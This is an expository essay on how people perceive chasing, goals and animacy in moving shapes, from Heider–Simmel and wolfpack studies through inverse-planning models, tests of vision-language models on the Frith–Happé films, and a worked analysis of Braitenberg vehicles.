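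Timing also affects whether people detect a pursuit. In *Chasing vs. Stalking* (2011), Gao and Scholl interrupted the wolf's pursuit with intervals in which it stood still, jiggled in place or moved at random. People playing the sheep coped well when the wolf paused or jiggled, but found it much harder to detect when it moved at random for long unbroken stretches. This result doesn't clearly favour either view. An observer adding up evidence might treat a pause and a random walk alike, since neither is pursuit. But the observer might also reason that a hunter that stops may still be hunting, while one that wanders off seems to have given up.

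Displays with connected discs give better evidence for the perceptual view. In *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016) compared ordinary displays with ones in which lines connected the wolf and the sheep to other discs. The discs moved the same way in both, and people knew they were looking for one disc chasing another, but they detected the chase less well when the lines were present. If they had been working it out from the discs' positions, they could have ignored the lines. The visual system apparently detects chases between whole objects, and treats a connected disc as only part of an object.

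### Arrowheads that point at the viewer's disc

In 2010 Gao and Scholl, with Gregory McCarthy, reported an illusion of pursuit that they named the wolfpack effect. Several arrowheads drift at random while each keeps turning to point at a moving disc. Together they seem to be hunting the disc, although none of them is following it. Discs with a pair of "eyes" produce the same impression.

This impression made people worse at their tasks. When the darts pointed at a disc, people were worse at detecting an actual pursuit elsewhere in the display. When they steered their own disc through the display, they kept away from darts that faced it. Darts that stayed side-on to the disc rotated just as much but had far less effect, so the turning itself was not what distracted people. van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, found a similar effect in a task unrelated to chasing.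 People used a cursor to collect dots of "food" as they appeared, and did worse when darts in the display turned to face the cursor.

These results are the best evidence that people cannot switch the impression off. People gain nothing by avoiding a harmless dart or collecting less food. Defenders of the judgement view would need to explain why people keep drawing a conclusion that is false, irrelevant and bad for their score. They could answer that the conclusion has become a habit, like reading, but a habit this fast and persistent is hard to distinguish from perception.

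What people perceive in the darts is less certain. People behave differently when the darts face them, but this doesn't by itself show that they see the darts as alive or as wanting something. Many animals have good reason to react to anything that turns toward them before working out what it is.

### The effort of finding a chase

Chasing does not pop out the way it should if it were like colour. Hauke Meyerhoff and colleagues tested this in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* by comparing searches for a chase with searches for objects of identical colour. They measured the search slope, the extra time that each additional object adds to the search, which is near zero when a target pops out. The slope for chases was twice as steep as the slope for matching colours, and they concluded that people have to search with effort through subsets of the objects.

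Finding two objects of the same colour is slow because it requires comparing objects with one another, unlike finding one red dot among green ones. Finding a chase takes even longer. Part of the reason may be that ten discs make 45 possible colour matches but 90 possible chases, because either member of a pair could be the wolf. That would give a ratio of two, perhaps by coincidence, since a chase also takes time to unfold, while a colour is visible immediately.

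*Testing model predictions for a chase detection task*, a conference abstract from the US Naval Research Laboratory, also calls chase detection demanding and tests an attention-based computer model of it. Liang and Finn (2026) found that people are more sensitive to a chase when they control one of the shapes themselves. Some made exploratory movements, such as heading toward a possible pursuer, much as someone who suspects a stranger is following them might cross the street to check. These people could recognise a chase from weaker signs.

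Together these findings rule out the strongest form of the perceptual view, on which chasing is as basic a visual feature as colour. But they don't show that viewers conclude that one disc is chasing another rather than see it. Finding a friend in a crowded station takes effort, but once you spot them, you don't have to work out who they are. Likewise, viewers could need to attend to the right two discs but then see the chase without having to infer it.

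### Ratings that detection does not match

Kawabe asked whether a cue that makes a shape look more alive also changes how well people detect a chase. In the first experiment, a triangle with two dark dots for eyes moved along a random path. The dots were near one corner, along one side, or spread out so that they looked less like eyes. One group of 95 people rated how much the triangle moved like a live animal, and another 92 rated how intentional its movement looked. Both ratings were higher when the eyes were at the front as the triangle moved, even when it travelled flat side first.

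In the second experiment, 22 people watched a green disc and eight triangles with eyes, and reported whether one of the triangles was chasing the disc. They did no worse when the eyes faced the disc, though they should have if eyes worked as the darts do in the wolfpack effect. They did slightly worse whenever the eyes were near a corner, whichever way the triangles were turned. Kawabe concludes that the effect of eye direction on the ratings comes from reasoning, presumably because people know that animals have eyes at the front.

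That is a sensible reading of the first experiment, but the second gives it only weak support. In some displays, both the eyes and the point of every triangle faced the disc, much as in the original wolfpack arrangement. Even these displays did not measurably hurt performance. Because the experiment missed an effect that others have found, it provides little evidence about a subtler one. Kawabe also chose the number of participants assuming a large effect, and acknowledges that the experiment could have missed a weaker one.

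The chase was also unusual because the chaser copied the disc's path with a delay of 1.5 seconds. At the speed Kawabe used, the disc covers almost 10 degrees of visual angle in that time, and the display was only 14 degrees wide. The "wolf" therefore retraced its prey's route from well behind instead of heading for its prey's current position, which makes it a poor match for the wolves used in 2009.

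### People who see chases sooner than others

To study differences between people, Varrier and colleagues showed each of 312 participants 84 six-second animations of two discs. Participants rated each animation on a scale from "moving independently" to "chasing" and said which disc was doing the chasing. As the chase became more direct, the average rating rose steeply, most sharply in the middle of the range, and people became better at naming the chaser. Some needed a much more direct pursuit than others before they called it a chase.

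About ten weeks later, 240 of the participants returned and rated new animations. Each person's earlier pattern of ratings predicted their new ratings somewhat better than the average pattern of everyone else did. People who scored as more extraverted and as having fewer communication difficulties tended to report chases on less evidence. In *Chasing the supernatural*, Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) report a link between perceiving animacy in motion and spiritual experiences.

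Stable differences between people are compatible with both the perceptual view and the judgement view. Some people may be readier to jump to conclusions, but people also differ stably in eyesight and in how they see colours. The differences could also come from how people use the slider, since someone who avoids the ends of a scale in March will probably avoid them in May. Varrier and colleagues accept that their ratings may mix what people see with how they decide. In a blindfold test, they expect written descriptions of very direct or very indirect chases to produce much the same ratings as the animations, while ratings of the ambiguous chases in between should depend on watching the motion.

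The participants had also heard a story beforehand. The experimenters told them that the discs traced the paths of real children in a park, so the ratings cannot show whether people credit plain discs with life of their own accord. (In a pilot without the story, 60 people wrote free descriptions, and these did shift from independent movement toward chasing as the pursuit became more direct.)

The story had more influence on a second task, in which two discs wandered, charged at each other, met and parted, and 319 people rated whether they were playing or fighting. Slow charges looked like play and fast ones like fighting. Varrier and colleagues acknowledge that the story of the park made people more likely to see play. The judgement view predicts this kind of influence, because what people had heard affected how they interpreted the movement. A third group did both tasks, and how readily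 its members saw a chase was only weakly related to how fast a charge had to be before they called it a fight. Noticing that two shapes are interacting and deciding what kind of interaction it is may therefore be partly separate abilities.

### What vision supplies and what viewers add

*The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2024) combines the two views in a computer model. One process searches the whole display at once for features of goal-directed movement. A second, more selective process then infers the intentions behind that movement. Searching the whole display at once seems to conflict with Meyerhoff's finding that people are slow to find chases. But the second process could cause the delay if the first produces many candidates that people have to check a few at a time.

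Shen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding biological motion through the lens of animate motion processing*, also distinguish fast visual detection of living things from inferences about their goals and minds. Human newborns and newly hatched chicks, which can have learned little about making inferences, prefer to look at dots that move like the joints of a walking animal, even after experimenters scramble the dots' positions so that they no longer form a body. The title of a conference poster by Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) states a similar result for brain activity: *Both visual and theory-of-mind computations explain unique variance in the social brain*. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think and want.

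People can see the movements in Heider and Simmel's film and still not describe any characters. *Impaired spontaneous anthropomorphizing despite intact perception and social knowledge* (2004), by Andrea Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs, describes a woman with a rare brain injury that damaged the amygdala on both sides. The amygdala is a small structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps people respond to threats and other emotionally important events. The woman described the film entirely in terms of shapes and movements, although her eyesight was normal and she could talk about other social scenes in the usual way. Eight patients with damage to a different region, the orbitofrontal cortex, did not have this difficulty.

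Her case doesn't settle which of the two views is right. The injury may have removed an impression of agency that vision normally provides, or it may have left that impression intact and removed the interest that leads people to describe it. Heberlein and Adolphs couldn't use the escape task to test this, because it was introduced five years later. If a patient like her could dodge the wolf in that task as well as anyone, the second explanation would be the better one.

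On present evidence, the perceptual view accounts well for the impression that one shape is heading for another, and probably for part of the impression that a shape is alive. These impressions depend on exact angles and on which parts of the display form a single object, and they affect people's performance even when people would do better to ignore them. They still require attention, as much of ordinary seeing does.

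The judgement view accounts better for most of what Heider and Simmel's students wrote. Nobody has found an angle or a speed that makes a triangle look like a jealous suitor. Students who watched the reversed film saw the same procession, but some described the large triangle as a fugitive and others as a landlord. The wolf disc is programmed to chase, but a viewer who calls it hungry is likewise adding something that these experiments have not shown that vision supplies.

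## How viewers work out goals from movement, and how often they are right

Researchers can check viewers' judgments about other goals against a shape's program, just as they can check whether the wolf disc is chasing the sheep. Psychologists have a fairly exact account of how people infer a goal from a path, and at least two groups have used programmed shapes to measure how often people name the right one.

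### Reasoning backwards from a route

The account grew out of work with infants. In an experiment that Torabian and Grossman describe, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds a shape that curved past a barrier to reach another shape. They then removed the barrier. In one test the shape made the same detour, and in the other it went straight. The infants looked longer at the detour, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. A preference for new movements would have produced the opposite result, because the infants had already seen the detour.

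Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect a thing with a goal to take the most efficient route that its surroundings allow. They called this way of interpreting movement the teleological stance. It involves only an action, a goal and the surroundings, and an infant who knows two can work out the third. For example, a detour on the way to a known goal suggests an obstacle, even if the infant cannot see one.

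Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this reasoning into mathematics. Planning starts from a goal and produces a route. Inverse planning starts from the route and asks which goal would have made it likely. The answer depends on two probabilities. The prior is how probable each goal was before anything moved, and the likelihood is how probable the observed route would be if the agent had that goal. Bayes' rule combines them:

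P(goal | route, surroundings) ∝ P(route | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal after seeing the route.

To calculate the likelihood, Baker and colleagues gave every move a penalty. A straight step has a penalty of 1, a diagonal step √2, and standing still 1 until the agent reaches its goal. Agents usually choose the move with the lowest expected total penalty but sometimes make mistakes, which are rarer when a parameter called β is higher. A move that adds 1 to the expected total is e^(−β) times as likely as the best move. This ratio is about 0.14 at β = 2, so the agent seldom strays, and about 0.61 at β = 0.5, so it strays often.

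### A wall, two goals and a wire

Suppose a shape rounds the end of a wall and heads towards A, while B lies in another direction. The shape may be trying to reach A, or it may be trying to reach B by a poor route. It may also have no destination and be heading for a lamp near A because it is wired to steer towards light, like some of Braitenberg's vehicles. The priors and likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

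| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the route | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.270 | 0.72 |
| Goal B | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.12 |
| Wire that steers towards light | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.16 |

The three products add up to 0.375, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. Goal A has become much more probable and goal B less probable. The wire's probability has risen in the same proportion as goal A's, because the route was equally likely under both explanations. Goal A is therefore still 4.5 times as probable as the wire, as it was before the shape moved, and a viewer who prefers goal A to the wire is relying entirely on what she thought beforehand.

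The probability that the shape has either goal has fallen from 0.90 to 0.84. I doubt many viewers would feel less sure, since watching a shape go around a wall seems to confirm that it wants to get somewhere.

A viewer who never thinks of the wire starts by giving each goal a probability of 0.5 and ends with 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B. Her probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the shape moves, so she is certain throughout that it has a goal. No route could change her mind about this, since even a very odd one would only persuade her that the shape plans badly.

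Watching longer helps only when the explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose someone moves the lamp away from A and the shape still heads for A. If the probability of this is 0.6 under the goal explanation and 0.05 under the wire explanation, the odds in favour of the goal rise from 4.5:1 to 54:1. Some other arrangement of wires might still produce the new route, since behaviour alone does not determine the mechanism behind it.

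Computer programs that infer goals from routes also depend on which explanations their designers include. The program in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers simulated agents' desires, beliefs and goals from their paths. It chooses among six categories of desire and a fixed set of beliefs about 24 places, and it relies on the agents taking nearly the shortest route. The researchers can check its answers because the simulator records the agents' true states. They do not argue that behaviour alone would identify those states.

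### Whether people reason this way

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on 16 people, who watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The maze had three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that was sometimes solid and sometimes had a gap. Each animation paused before the dot reached its goal, and the viewers rated how likely each of the three was.

Viewers' answers were most informative when the wall had a gap, because they showed that viewers took account of a route the dot had not used. When the wall was solid, a dot on its way to A or B had to go round it, and viewers rated the two goals about equally likely. When there was a gap, a dot heading for B could have taken a short cut through it. If the dot went round the wall anyway, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps fitted both goals equally well.

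The best version of the model allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the viewers' ratings. A version with one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82. But a much simpler rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards, had a correlation of 0.96. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The best model's correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the simple rule.

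The overall figures are weak evidence that people do anything as elaborate as inverse planning. The main evidence comes from the minority of animations in which inverse planning and the simple rule give different answers, especially those with a gap. These are the right animations for testing the idea, and viewers clearly used the whole path in them.

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality*, propose that viewers also learn how efficiently a particular agent normally moves and judge its later movements against that baseline. If someone always dawdles, viewers can infer little about their goal from seeing them dawdle towards a shop.

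A high correlation with people's ratings shows that a model predicts their answers, not that the answers are correct. Baker and colleagues had also told the viewers that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a goal. This ruled out from the start any simple mechanism, such as a wire that makes a vehicle steer by light. The experiments are good evidence about how people choose among goals, but they don't show how people decide that a thing has a goal.

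### Simulated agents with programmed states

Pantelis and colleagues (2014), at Rutgers University, compared viewers' answers with the truth. They built a two-dimensional world in which agents with simulated vision, memory and decision-making collected "food" and met one another. At any moment each agent was in one of four programmed states: attacking, exploring, fleeing or gathering food. Viewers had to identify these changing states from the agents' movements alone.

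Viewers' answers correlated strongly with the programmed states and with one another. In the version of this work presented in 2011, viewers classified the states correctly 52% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, according to IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, a summary from a US research-training programme.

This is strong evidence that viewers don't merely project their own thoughts onto moving shapes, because projection would not make their answers match the program. When viewers invented their own categories of behaviour, the moments at which they thought an agent had switched from one to another still correlated with the real switches, so the match wasn't only due to the experimenters supplying the right categories.

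Pantelis and colleagues wrote a Bayesian model that inferred the agents' states from their movement. They fitted it to the true states without using the viewers' answers, yet its inferences matched those answers better than they matched the truth. When viewers were wrong, the model tended to make the same mistake. Many of the errors probably came from ambiguous movements, since an agent that is exploring may look just like one that is searching for food.

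In later experiments, Pantelis used simulated evolution to breed agents that coped better with their world. Viewers judged these agents more intelligent and more human-like than the unevolved ones, and were better at telling their states apart. This would be expected if people assume that agents behave efficiently, because that assumption is closer to the truth for evolved agents.

As with the wolf disc, the accuracy figure does not show that viewers are right when they add a feeling, such as anger, to the programmed state. Every agent also had a programmed goal, so the experiment could not test whether viewers see goals where there are none.

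### Adding physics to the inference

Many social events in the 1944 film depend on physical ones, such as a blow or a door that will not open. Baker and colleagues' maze had walls but no weight or force. Ying, Huang and colleagues added weight and force in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026). They generated 500 animations in which two trapezoids push, carry and fight over discs. The trapezoids differ in size and strength and can see only part of the scene. In one animation, the green trapezoid is too large to get past a barrier, so the red one brings it a disc and they carry the disc together. A viewer who ignored size might wonder why the green one had not fetched the disc itself.

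Ying and colleagues asked 200 people to watch some of 100 test animations and choose each trapezoid's goal from a list of 36. The viewers also said whether the two trapezoids were friendly, neutral or adversarial.

| What viewers judged | Options | Correct by guessing | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of each trapezoid | 36 | 3% | 78% |
| Relation between the two | 3 | 33% | 89% |

Ying and colleagues' viewers did much better than those at Rutgers, even though they had more goals to choose from. But the tasks were very different. Each trapezoid had one goal for the whole animation, whereas the Rutgers agents kept changing state. Ying and colleagues' viewers had also completed a tutorial and a quiz on how the trapezoids behave.

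Their computer model, SIMPLE, starts with a guess about the trapezoids' goals, relation and strengths, then simulates the movement that guess would produce. It compares the simulated paths with the real ones, finds a stretch where they differ, revises the guess to fit that stretch better, and either keeps or rejects the revision. It tracks 15 guesses at once and repeats the process six times. It assigns a higher probability to guesses whose simulated paths are closer to the real ones.

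SIMPLE's answers correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. The correlations were below 0.6 for all the alternatives, which included a version of inverse planning without physics, a neural network trained on the animations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025. The neural network did especially poorly on a tug of war. When two trapezoids pulled the same disc towards different corners, it tended to classify them as cooperating, presumably because they moved together.

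These results support the view that people use what they know about weight and force to judge goals, but they are weaker evidence that people run anything like SIMPLE's simulations. SIMPLE has an advantage because it uses the same kind of planner and physics engine that produced the animations. It also did worse than people when the trapezoids competed for a disc, identifying 59% of the goals against people's 76%. Ying and colleagues doubt that it reflects how people make these judgements at a glance, because it needs so much computation.

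In a smaller test in the same project, the experimenters assigned goals to three people, who steered the trapezoids from a keyboard to make animations matching those generated by a planning program. Viewers' most common answer named the right goal 96.5% of the time for the human-made animations and 97% of the time for the computer-generated ones. Their ratings did little to distinguish the two sets, which they judged almost equally likely as human behaviour, at 4.06 and 3.98 out of 5.

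### Infants who watch helpers and hinderers

Infants' expectations about efficiency go beyond detours. Psychologists have long held that people expect agents to seek rewards and minimise effort, and Liu and Spelke (2016) ask whether infants' earliest understanding of agents centres on this assumption. According to Ying and colleagues, infants can weigh the effort an action takes against the value of its goal from about ten months. An infant who sees a shape climb a steep hill for one object but refuse to climb it for another could work out that the shape values the first object more.

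One shape's goal can also depend on another's. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a shape trying to get up a hill while a second shape pushed it up or a third pushed it down. Torabian and Grossman report that infants could tell these social goals apart at about three months and preferred the helper about three months later. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to such scenes, so that a model could infer whether one agent was trying to help or hinder another.

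The preference for helpers has not replicated well. ManyBabies, an international network of infant laboratories, repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories with 567 infants aged about five to ten months. Only 49% chose the helper, about the share expected by chance.

The failed replication is stronger evidence against an early liking for helpers than against early goal attribution. Infants might see that one shape is pushing another up the hill and not care, or they might not attribute a goal to the climber at all. Their choice between two toys cannot distinguish these possibilities. The failed replication does not directly affect the barrier experiments, which measured looking time instead.

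The larger study's result affects some of the evidence that infants track what others know. In another of Hamlin's studies, ten-month-olds watched a puppet lion show a preference for one of two objects. Two puppet elephants then opened doors that let the lion reach one or the other. The infants preferred the elephant that gave the lion its favourite, but only if the elephants had seen the lion's earlier choice. This test depends on infants preferring whoever helps, a preference the larger study failed to find.

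### Monkeys and the Frith–Happé triangles

In 2000 the psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé introduced a set of silent films that is now a standard test of whether people attribute mental states to shapes. Each film shows two triangles for about 20 seconds. In some, the triangles drift at random. In others, one triangle is shown pursuing a simple goal, such as chasing or following the other. In a third kind, one is shown influencing the other's state of mind by coaxing, mocking or tricking it.

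Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, showed twelve of these films to six rhesus monkeys. Earlier research had found that people look at each spot longest in films about states of mind, for less time in films about simple goals, and for the least time in films of random movement. The monkeys instead looked at each spot longest in the films about simple goals, and even that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much movement each film contained.

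The monkeys also paid little attention to the films. They watched the screen only 30% of the time, whereas monkeys in the same laboratory typically watch films of other monkeys, food or predators 60–80% of the time. They may have been unable to see goals in the triangles, or they may simply have had no interest in them. The plots were also better suited to humans, since monkeys do not mock or seduce one another.

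Other experiments suggest that monkeys attribute goals more selectively than people do. Marmosets looked longer when another marmoset, or a robot resembling one, acted against its apparent goal, but not when a plain black box did. Squirrel monkeys and Japanese macaques responded to moving dots as if the dots were animals, but only after long training with rewards, so they may have learned which movements earned food. Chimpanzees and bonobos have given more promising results, though the shapes in the bonobo study had eyes. Attributing goals to other animals seems fairly widespread among primates, but spontaneously attributing them to a plain triangle may be largely human.

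People disagree about whether some of the Frith–Happé films show social interaction. Emily Finn, Rekha Varrier and colleagues analysed the responses of 1,049 adults to ten of the films, as reported in The Transmitter's *People’s perceptions of ‘social’ animations don’t always square with researchers’ labels*. Nearly everyone agreed that certain films were non-social, including one in which triangles move like billiard balls. Other films divided viewers, and people leaned slightly towards seeing social content overall. Finn's team suggest that evolution may have favoured this tendency because missing a social signal usually does more harm than imagining one.

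Viewers who readily see agency in movement would, in Bayesian terms, have a high prior on agents. Such a prior could be useful overall and still produce many false alarms when some moving objects are simple machines wired to steer by light.

### Vision-language models as viewers

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and replies in text. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave twelve Frith–Happé films to nine such models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and asked what was happening. They scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles.

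On the films about states of mind, the models averaged 2.31, compared with 4.3 for typical adults and 2.9 for autistic adults in an earlier study. The models were much closer to typical adults on the films about simple goals and random movement. They could describe one triangle following another but seldom described one coaxing another.

This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the models never saw the films move. Zhang and colleagues tiled 16 frames from each film into a single still picture, which left more than a second between frames. Human impressions of a blow or a chase depend on much finer timing. When the frames were numbered to show their order, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the films about states of mind, less to those about simple goals and least to the random ones. None did so without the numbers. Part of the models' difficulty was therefore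 working out the order of events.

The order of events may have mattered less to the models than it does to people, however. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the frames for four of the models, the average scores barely changed. When Heider and Simmel reversed their film, viewers swapped the attacker and the victim. The models may have made a similar swap without changing their average scores, since a description can attribute just as much intention to the wrong triangle. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were matching familiar patterns of movement instead of following what happened.

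The scoring is another reason for doubt. Three language models graded the models' descriptions, whereas people had graded the human descriptions, and nobody measured how well the two kinds of grader agree on the models' descriptions. A low score shows only that the tested models failed to work out the film-makers' story from a picture that left out most of the movement.

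## Braitenberg's vehicles and the wiring behind fear, aggression and love

Braitenberg's *Vehicles* starts from the wiring inside a moving object, whereas a viewer of the Heider–Simmel film can judge a shape only by its path. The book introduces fourteen types of vehicle, adding parts as it goes. For each one, Braitenberg lists the parts, works out how they would make the vehicle move, and supplies the words he expects an onlooker to use to describe it. The early vehicles are simple enough that a reader can check with a little arithmetic whether those words fit.

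### One sensor and one motor

Vehicle 1 has a sensor at the front, a motor at the back and a wire between them. The motor runs faster when the sensor detects more of something, such as heat. The vehicle cannot steer, but friction and bumps keep knocking it off a straight course.

If the sensor detects heat, Vehicle 1 moves quickly through warm places and slowly through cold ones. According to lecture notes from Sarah Lawrence College, it therefore appears to like the cold and dislike the heat. Suppose it crosses a warm patch at 8 cm/s and a cold patch at 2 cm/s, each one metre wide. The crossings take 12.5 and 50 seconds, so it spends four times as long in the cold patch. Researchers often judge what an animal prefers by where it spends its time, and by that measure Vehicle 1 prefers the cold. But it can't turn towards a cold place or compare two places.

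Biologists call this kind of response a kinesis, in which the stimulus changes an animal's speed but not its direction. Steering towards or away from a stimulus is a taxis, and Braitenberg added a second sensor and a second motor to make this possible.

### Two sensors and two motors

Vehicles 2 and 3 have a sensor on each side at the front and a motor-driven wheel on each side at the back. When one wheel runs faster, the vehicle turns towards the slower wheel.

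The wires can vary in two ways, which together give four vehicles. They can be uncrossed, so that each sensor controls the wheel on its own side, or crossed, so that it controls the wheel on the opposite side. They can also be excitatory, so that a stronger signal speeds up the motor, or inhibitory, so that a stronger signal slows it down.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the vehicle and to its left. The left sensor is nearer and reads 0.8, while the right sensor reads 0.5. An excitatory wire sets a wheel's speed, in cm/s, to 10 times the reading, and an inhibitory wire sets it to 10 times (1 minus the reading). The vehicle's forward speed is the average of the two wheel speeds. Its turning rate, in radians per second, is the right wheel's speed minus the left's, divided by the 10 cm between the wheels. A positive rate means a turn to the left.

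Vehicle 2a has uncrossed excitatory wires. Its left wheel runs at 8 cm/s and its right wheel at 5 cm/s, so it moves forward at 6.5 cm/s and turns right, away from the lamp, at 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) per second. As it moves away, both sensor readings fall and it slows down, reaching 1 cm/s where both read 0.1. Braitenberg calls it a COWARD because it is restless near a source and calms down only where it can barely detect one.

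The coward, Vehicle 2a, attacks in one situation. According to the University of Sussex notes, it may hit a source that is directly ahead. Both sensors then give the same reading, so the wheels run at the same speed and the vehicle accelerates straight into the source. This requires perfect aim, because any error makes one reading larger and turns the vehicle away.

Vehicle 2b has the same excitatory wires, but crossed. The left sensor drives the right wheel at 8 cm/s and the right sensor drives the left wheel at 5 cm/s. The vehicle still moves at 6.5 cm/s, but it turns towards the lamp at 0.3 radians per second. Once it faces the lamp, the two readings become equal and it stops turning. The readings rise as it gets closer, so it speeds up, reaching 9 cm/s when both sensors read 0.9, and hits the lamp at close to top speed. Braitenberg calls it AGGRESSIVE. He describes 2a and 2b as both disliking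 sources and differing only in how they respond to them.

Vehicle 3a has uncrossed inhibitory wires. A signal can slow a motor only if the motor is already running, so this vehicle needs a built-in drive, which in the example moves it at 10 cm/s in complete darkness. Near the lamp, its left wheel runs at 2 cm/s and its right wheel at 5 cm/s, so it turns towards the lamp at 0.3 radians per second while moving at 3.5 cm/s. As it approaches, it slows to 1 cm/s where both sensors read 0.9, and it stops where they read 1. Braitenberg writes that it LOVES the source and stays nearby "in quiet admiration".

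Vehicle 3b has crossed inhibitory wires. Its left wheel runs at 5 cm/s and its right wheel at 2 cm/s, so it turns away from the lamp, again at 0.3 radians per second while moving at 3.5 cm/s. It lingers in bright places because it is slow there, then speeds up as it moves into the dark. Braitenberg calls it an EXPLORER, which likes the source it has found but "keeps an eye open" for a stronger one.

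| Vehicle | Wires | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) | Forward speed (cm/s) | Turn (rad/s) | Braitenberg's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Uncrossed, excitatory | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.3 away from the lamp | Coward |
| 2b | Crossed, excitatory | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.3 towards the lamp | Aggressive |
| 3a | Uncrossed, inhibitory | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.3 towards the lamp | Loves |
| 3b | Crossed, inhibitory | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.3 away from the lamp | Explorer |

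The aggressive vehicle and the loving one make the same turn. Crossing the wires reverses a vehicle's turn, and so does changing them from excitatory to inhibitory, so making both changes leaves the turn as it was. Only the change to inhibitory wires affects the speed. What separates "aggression" from "love" is therefore that one vehicle speeds up near the lamp and the other slows down. (The slower vehicle also follows a tighter curve, with a radius of about 12 cm against 22 cm, because it covers less ground while turning at the same rate.)

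Real viewers use speed in much the same way, as Varrier and colleagues found with playing and fighting discs. An onlooker who says that Vehicle 2b speeds up as it nears the lamp is right. Braitenberg's imagined onlooker also says that it moves as if it wanted to destroy the lamp, but nothing in the vehicle's two wires corresponds to such a wish.

### What the wiring guarantees

Braitenberg worked out these movements by intuition, and for decades most people who built the vehicles did the same. In *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3* (2012), the roboticist Iñaki Rañó analyses the movements mathematically and points out that Braitenberg never formally defined an increasing or decreasing connection. The straight-line rules in the example above are one choice among many, and some of the behaviours may not occur under other rules.

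Rañó, in *Biologically Inspired Navigation Primitives*, gives the fullest analysis. It assumes a single stimulus that varies smoothly from place to place, sensors without noise, and wheels that never run backwards. For a small vehicle, the movement is then approximately:

forward speed ≈ F(s)

turning rate ≈ ∓ (δ/d) × F′(s) × g

Here, s is the strength of the stimulus midway between the sensors, and F is the rule that converts a reading into a wheel speed. F′ is the slope of that rule, positive for excitatory wires and negative for inhibitory ones. The stimulus rises towards the vehicle's left at a rate g, the sensors are δ apart and the wheels are d apart. The minus sign applies to uncrossed wires and the plus sign to crossed ones. In the lamp example, F′ is 10 or −10, the difference between the readings (δ × g) is 0.3, and d is 10. These values give the four turns in the table.

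The formula also shows that the body affects how fast the vehicle turns. With the same wiring, a vehicle turns faster if its sensors are further apart and more slowly if its wheels are further apart.

Rañó then asks where each vehicle ends up. For the excitatory vehicles, he assumes that the stimulus fades to its lowest value at the edge of some region and that the wheels stop there, so neither vehicle can leave the region. As long as the stimulus is still changing at the edge, Vehicle 2a always reaches the edge eventually and stays there. Rañó simulated it from one starting point with 60 different headings, and every path ended at the edge. Depending on its speed and the shape of the stimulus, the vehicle may weave from side to side or stray from the most direct line on the way, but it does retreat until it barely senses the source, as Braitenberg described.

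Vehicle 2b never settles. It could stay still only at the edge, with its back exactly towards the stimulus, and any slight disturbance would turn it round and send it back in. Braitenberg's version ends its run by hitting the lamp, but Rañó's stimulus isn't a solid object, so the vehicle drives through the brightest part and out the other side. Tiny differences in where it started can greatly change where it goes next. In an earlier paper, *A systematic analysis of the Braitenberg vehicle 2b for point-like stimulus sources* (2012), Rañó found complex and unexpected paths around a single point-like source.

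The claim that Vehicle 3a will stay with its lamp for ever is less secure. The vehicle comes to rest only if its wheel speed falls to exactly zero at the peak of the stimulus. If the lamp in the example were a little dimmer, so that the sensors never read more than 0.9, the vehicle would still be moving at 1 cm/s at the brightest point and would creep past without ever stopping.

Even when there is a resting place, the vehicle may not settle there. The standard test of whether a moving system returns to a resting point after a small push is inconclusive at the peak, and in *Biologically Inspired Navigation Primitives* Rañó relies on intuition to say that 3a should be stable there. *Results on the Convergence of Braitenberg Vehicle 3a* (2014) examines parabolic stimuli and finds that the approach is stable only under certain conditions. The vehicle can also swing from side to side or repeat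 the same path forever. Whether it comes to rest in quiet admiration therefore depends partly on how the light falls off around the lamp.

Vehicle 3b, by contrast, tends to veer away from any straight path towards the source, whichever way the light curves. Rañó concludes that it suits avoidance. The Sussex notes have it coming to rest facing away from the source, which can happen, but a slight disturbance would send it off. Both inhibitory vehicles are also still moving at the edge of the stimulus, so unlike 2a and 2b they can leave altogether. (Readers who consult Rañó's simulations should know that the text there swaps the labels 3a and 3b, contrary to the analysis before it.)

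### An aggressive robot that hits nothing

Rañó later built Vehicle 2b's wiring into a real robot, with open space as the stimulus. A laser scanner measured the free area on each side, and more free area on the left made the right wheel run faster, so the robot turned towards open space and sped up in it. Near an obstacle the stimulus fell towards zero, and the robot slowed and turned. The wiring that makes Vehicle 2b look aggressive therefore kept the robot from hitting anything, and an onlooker who did not know the wiring might well have called the robot careful.

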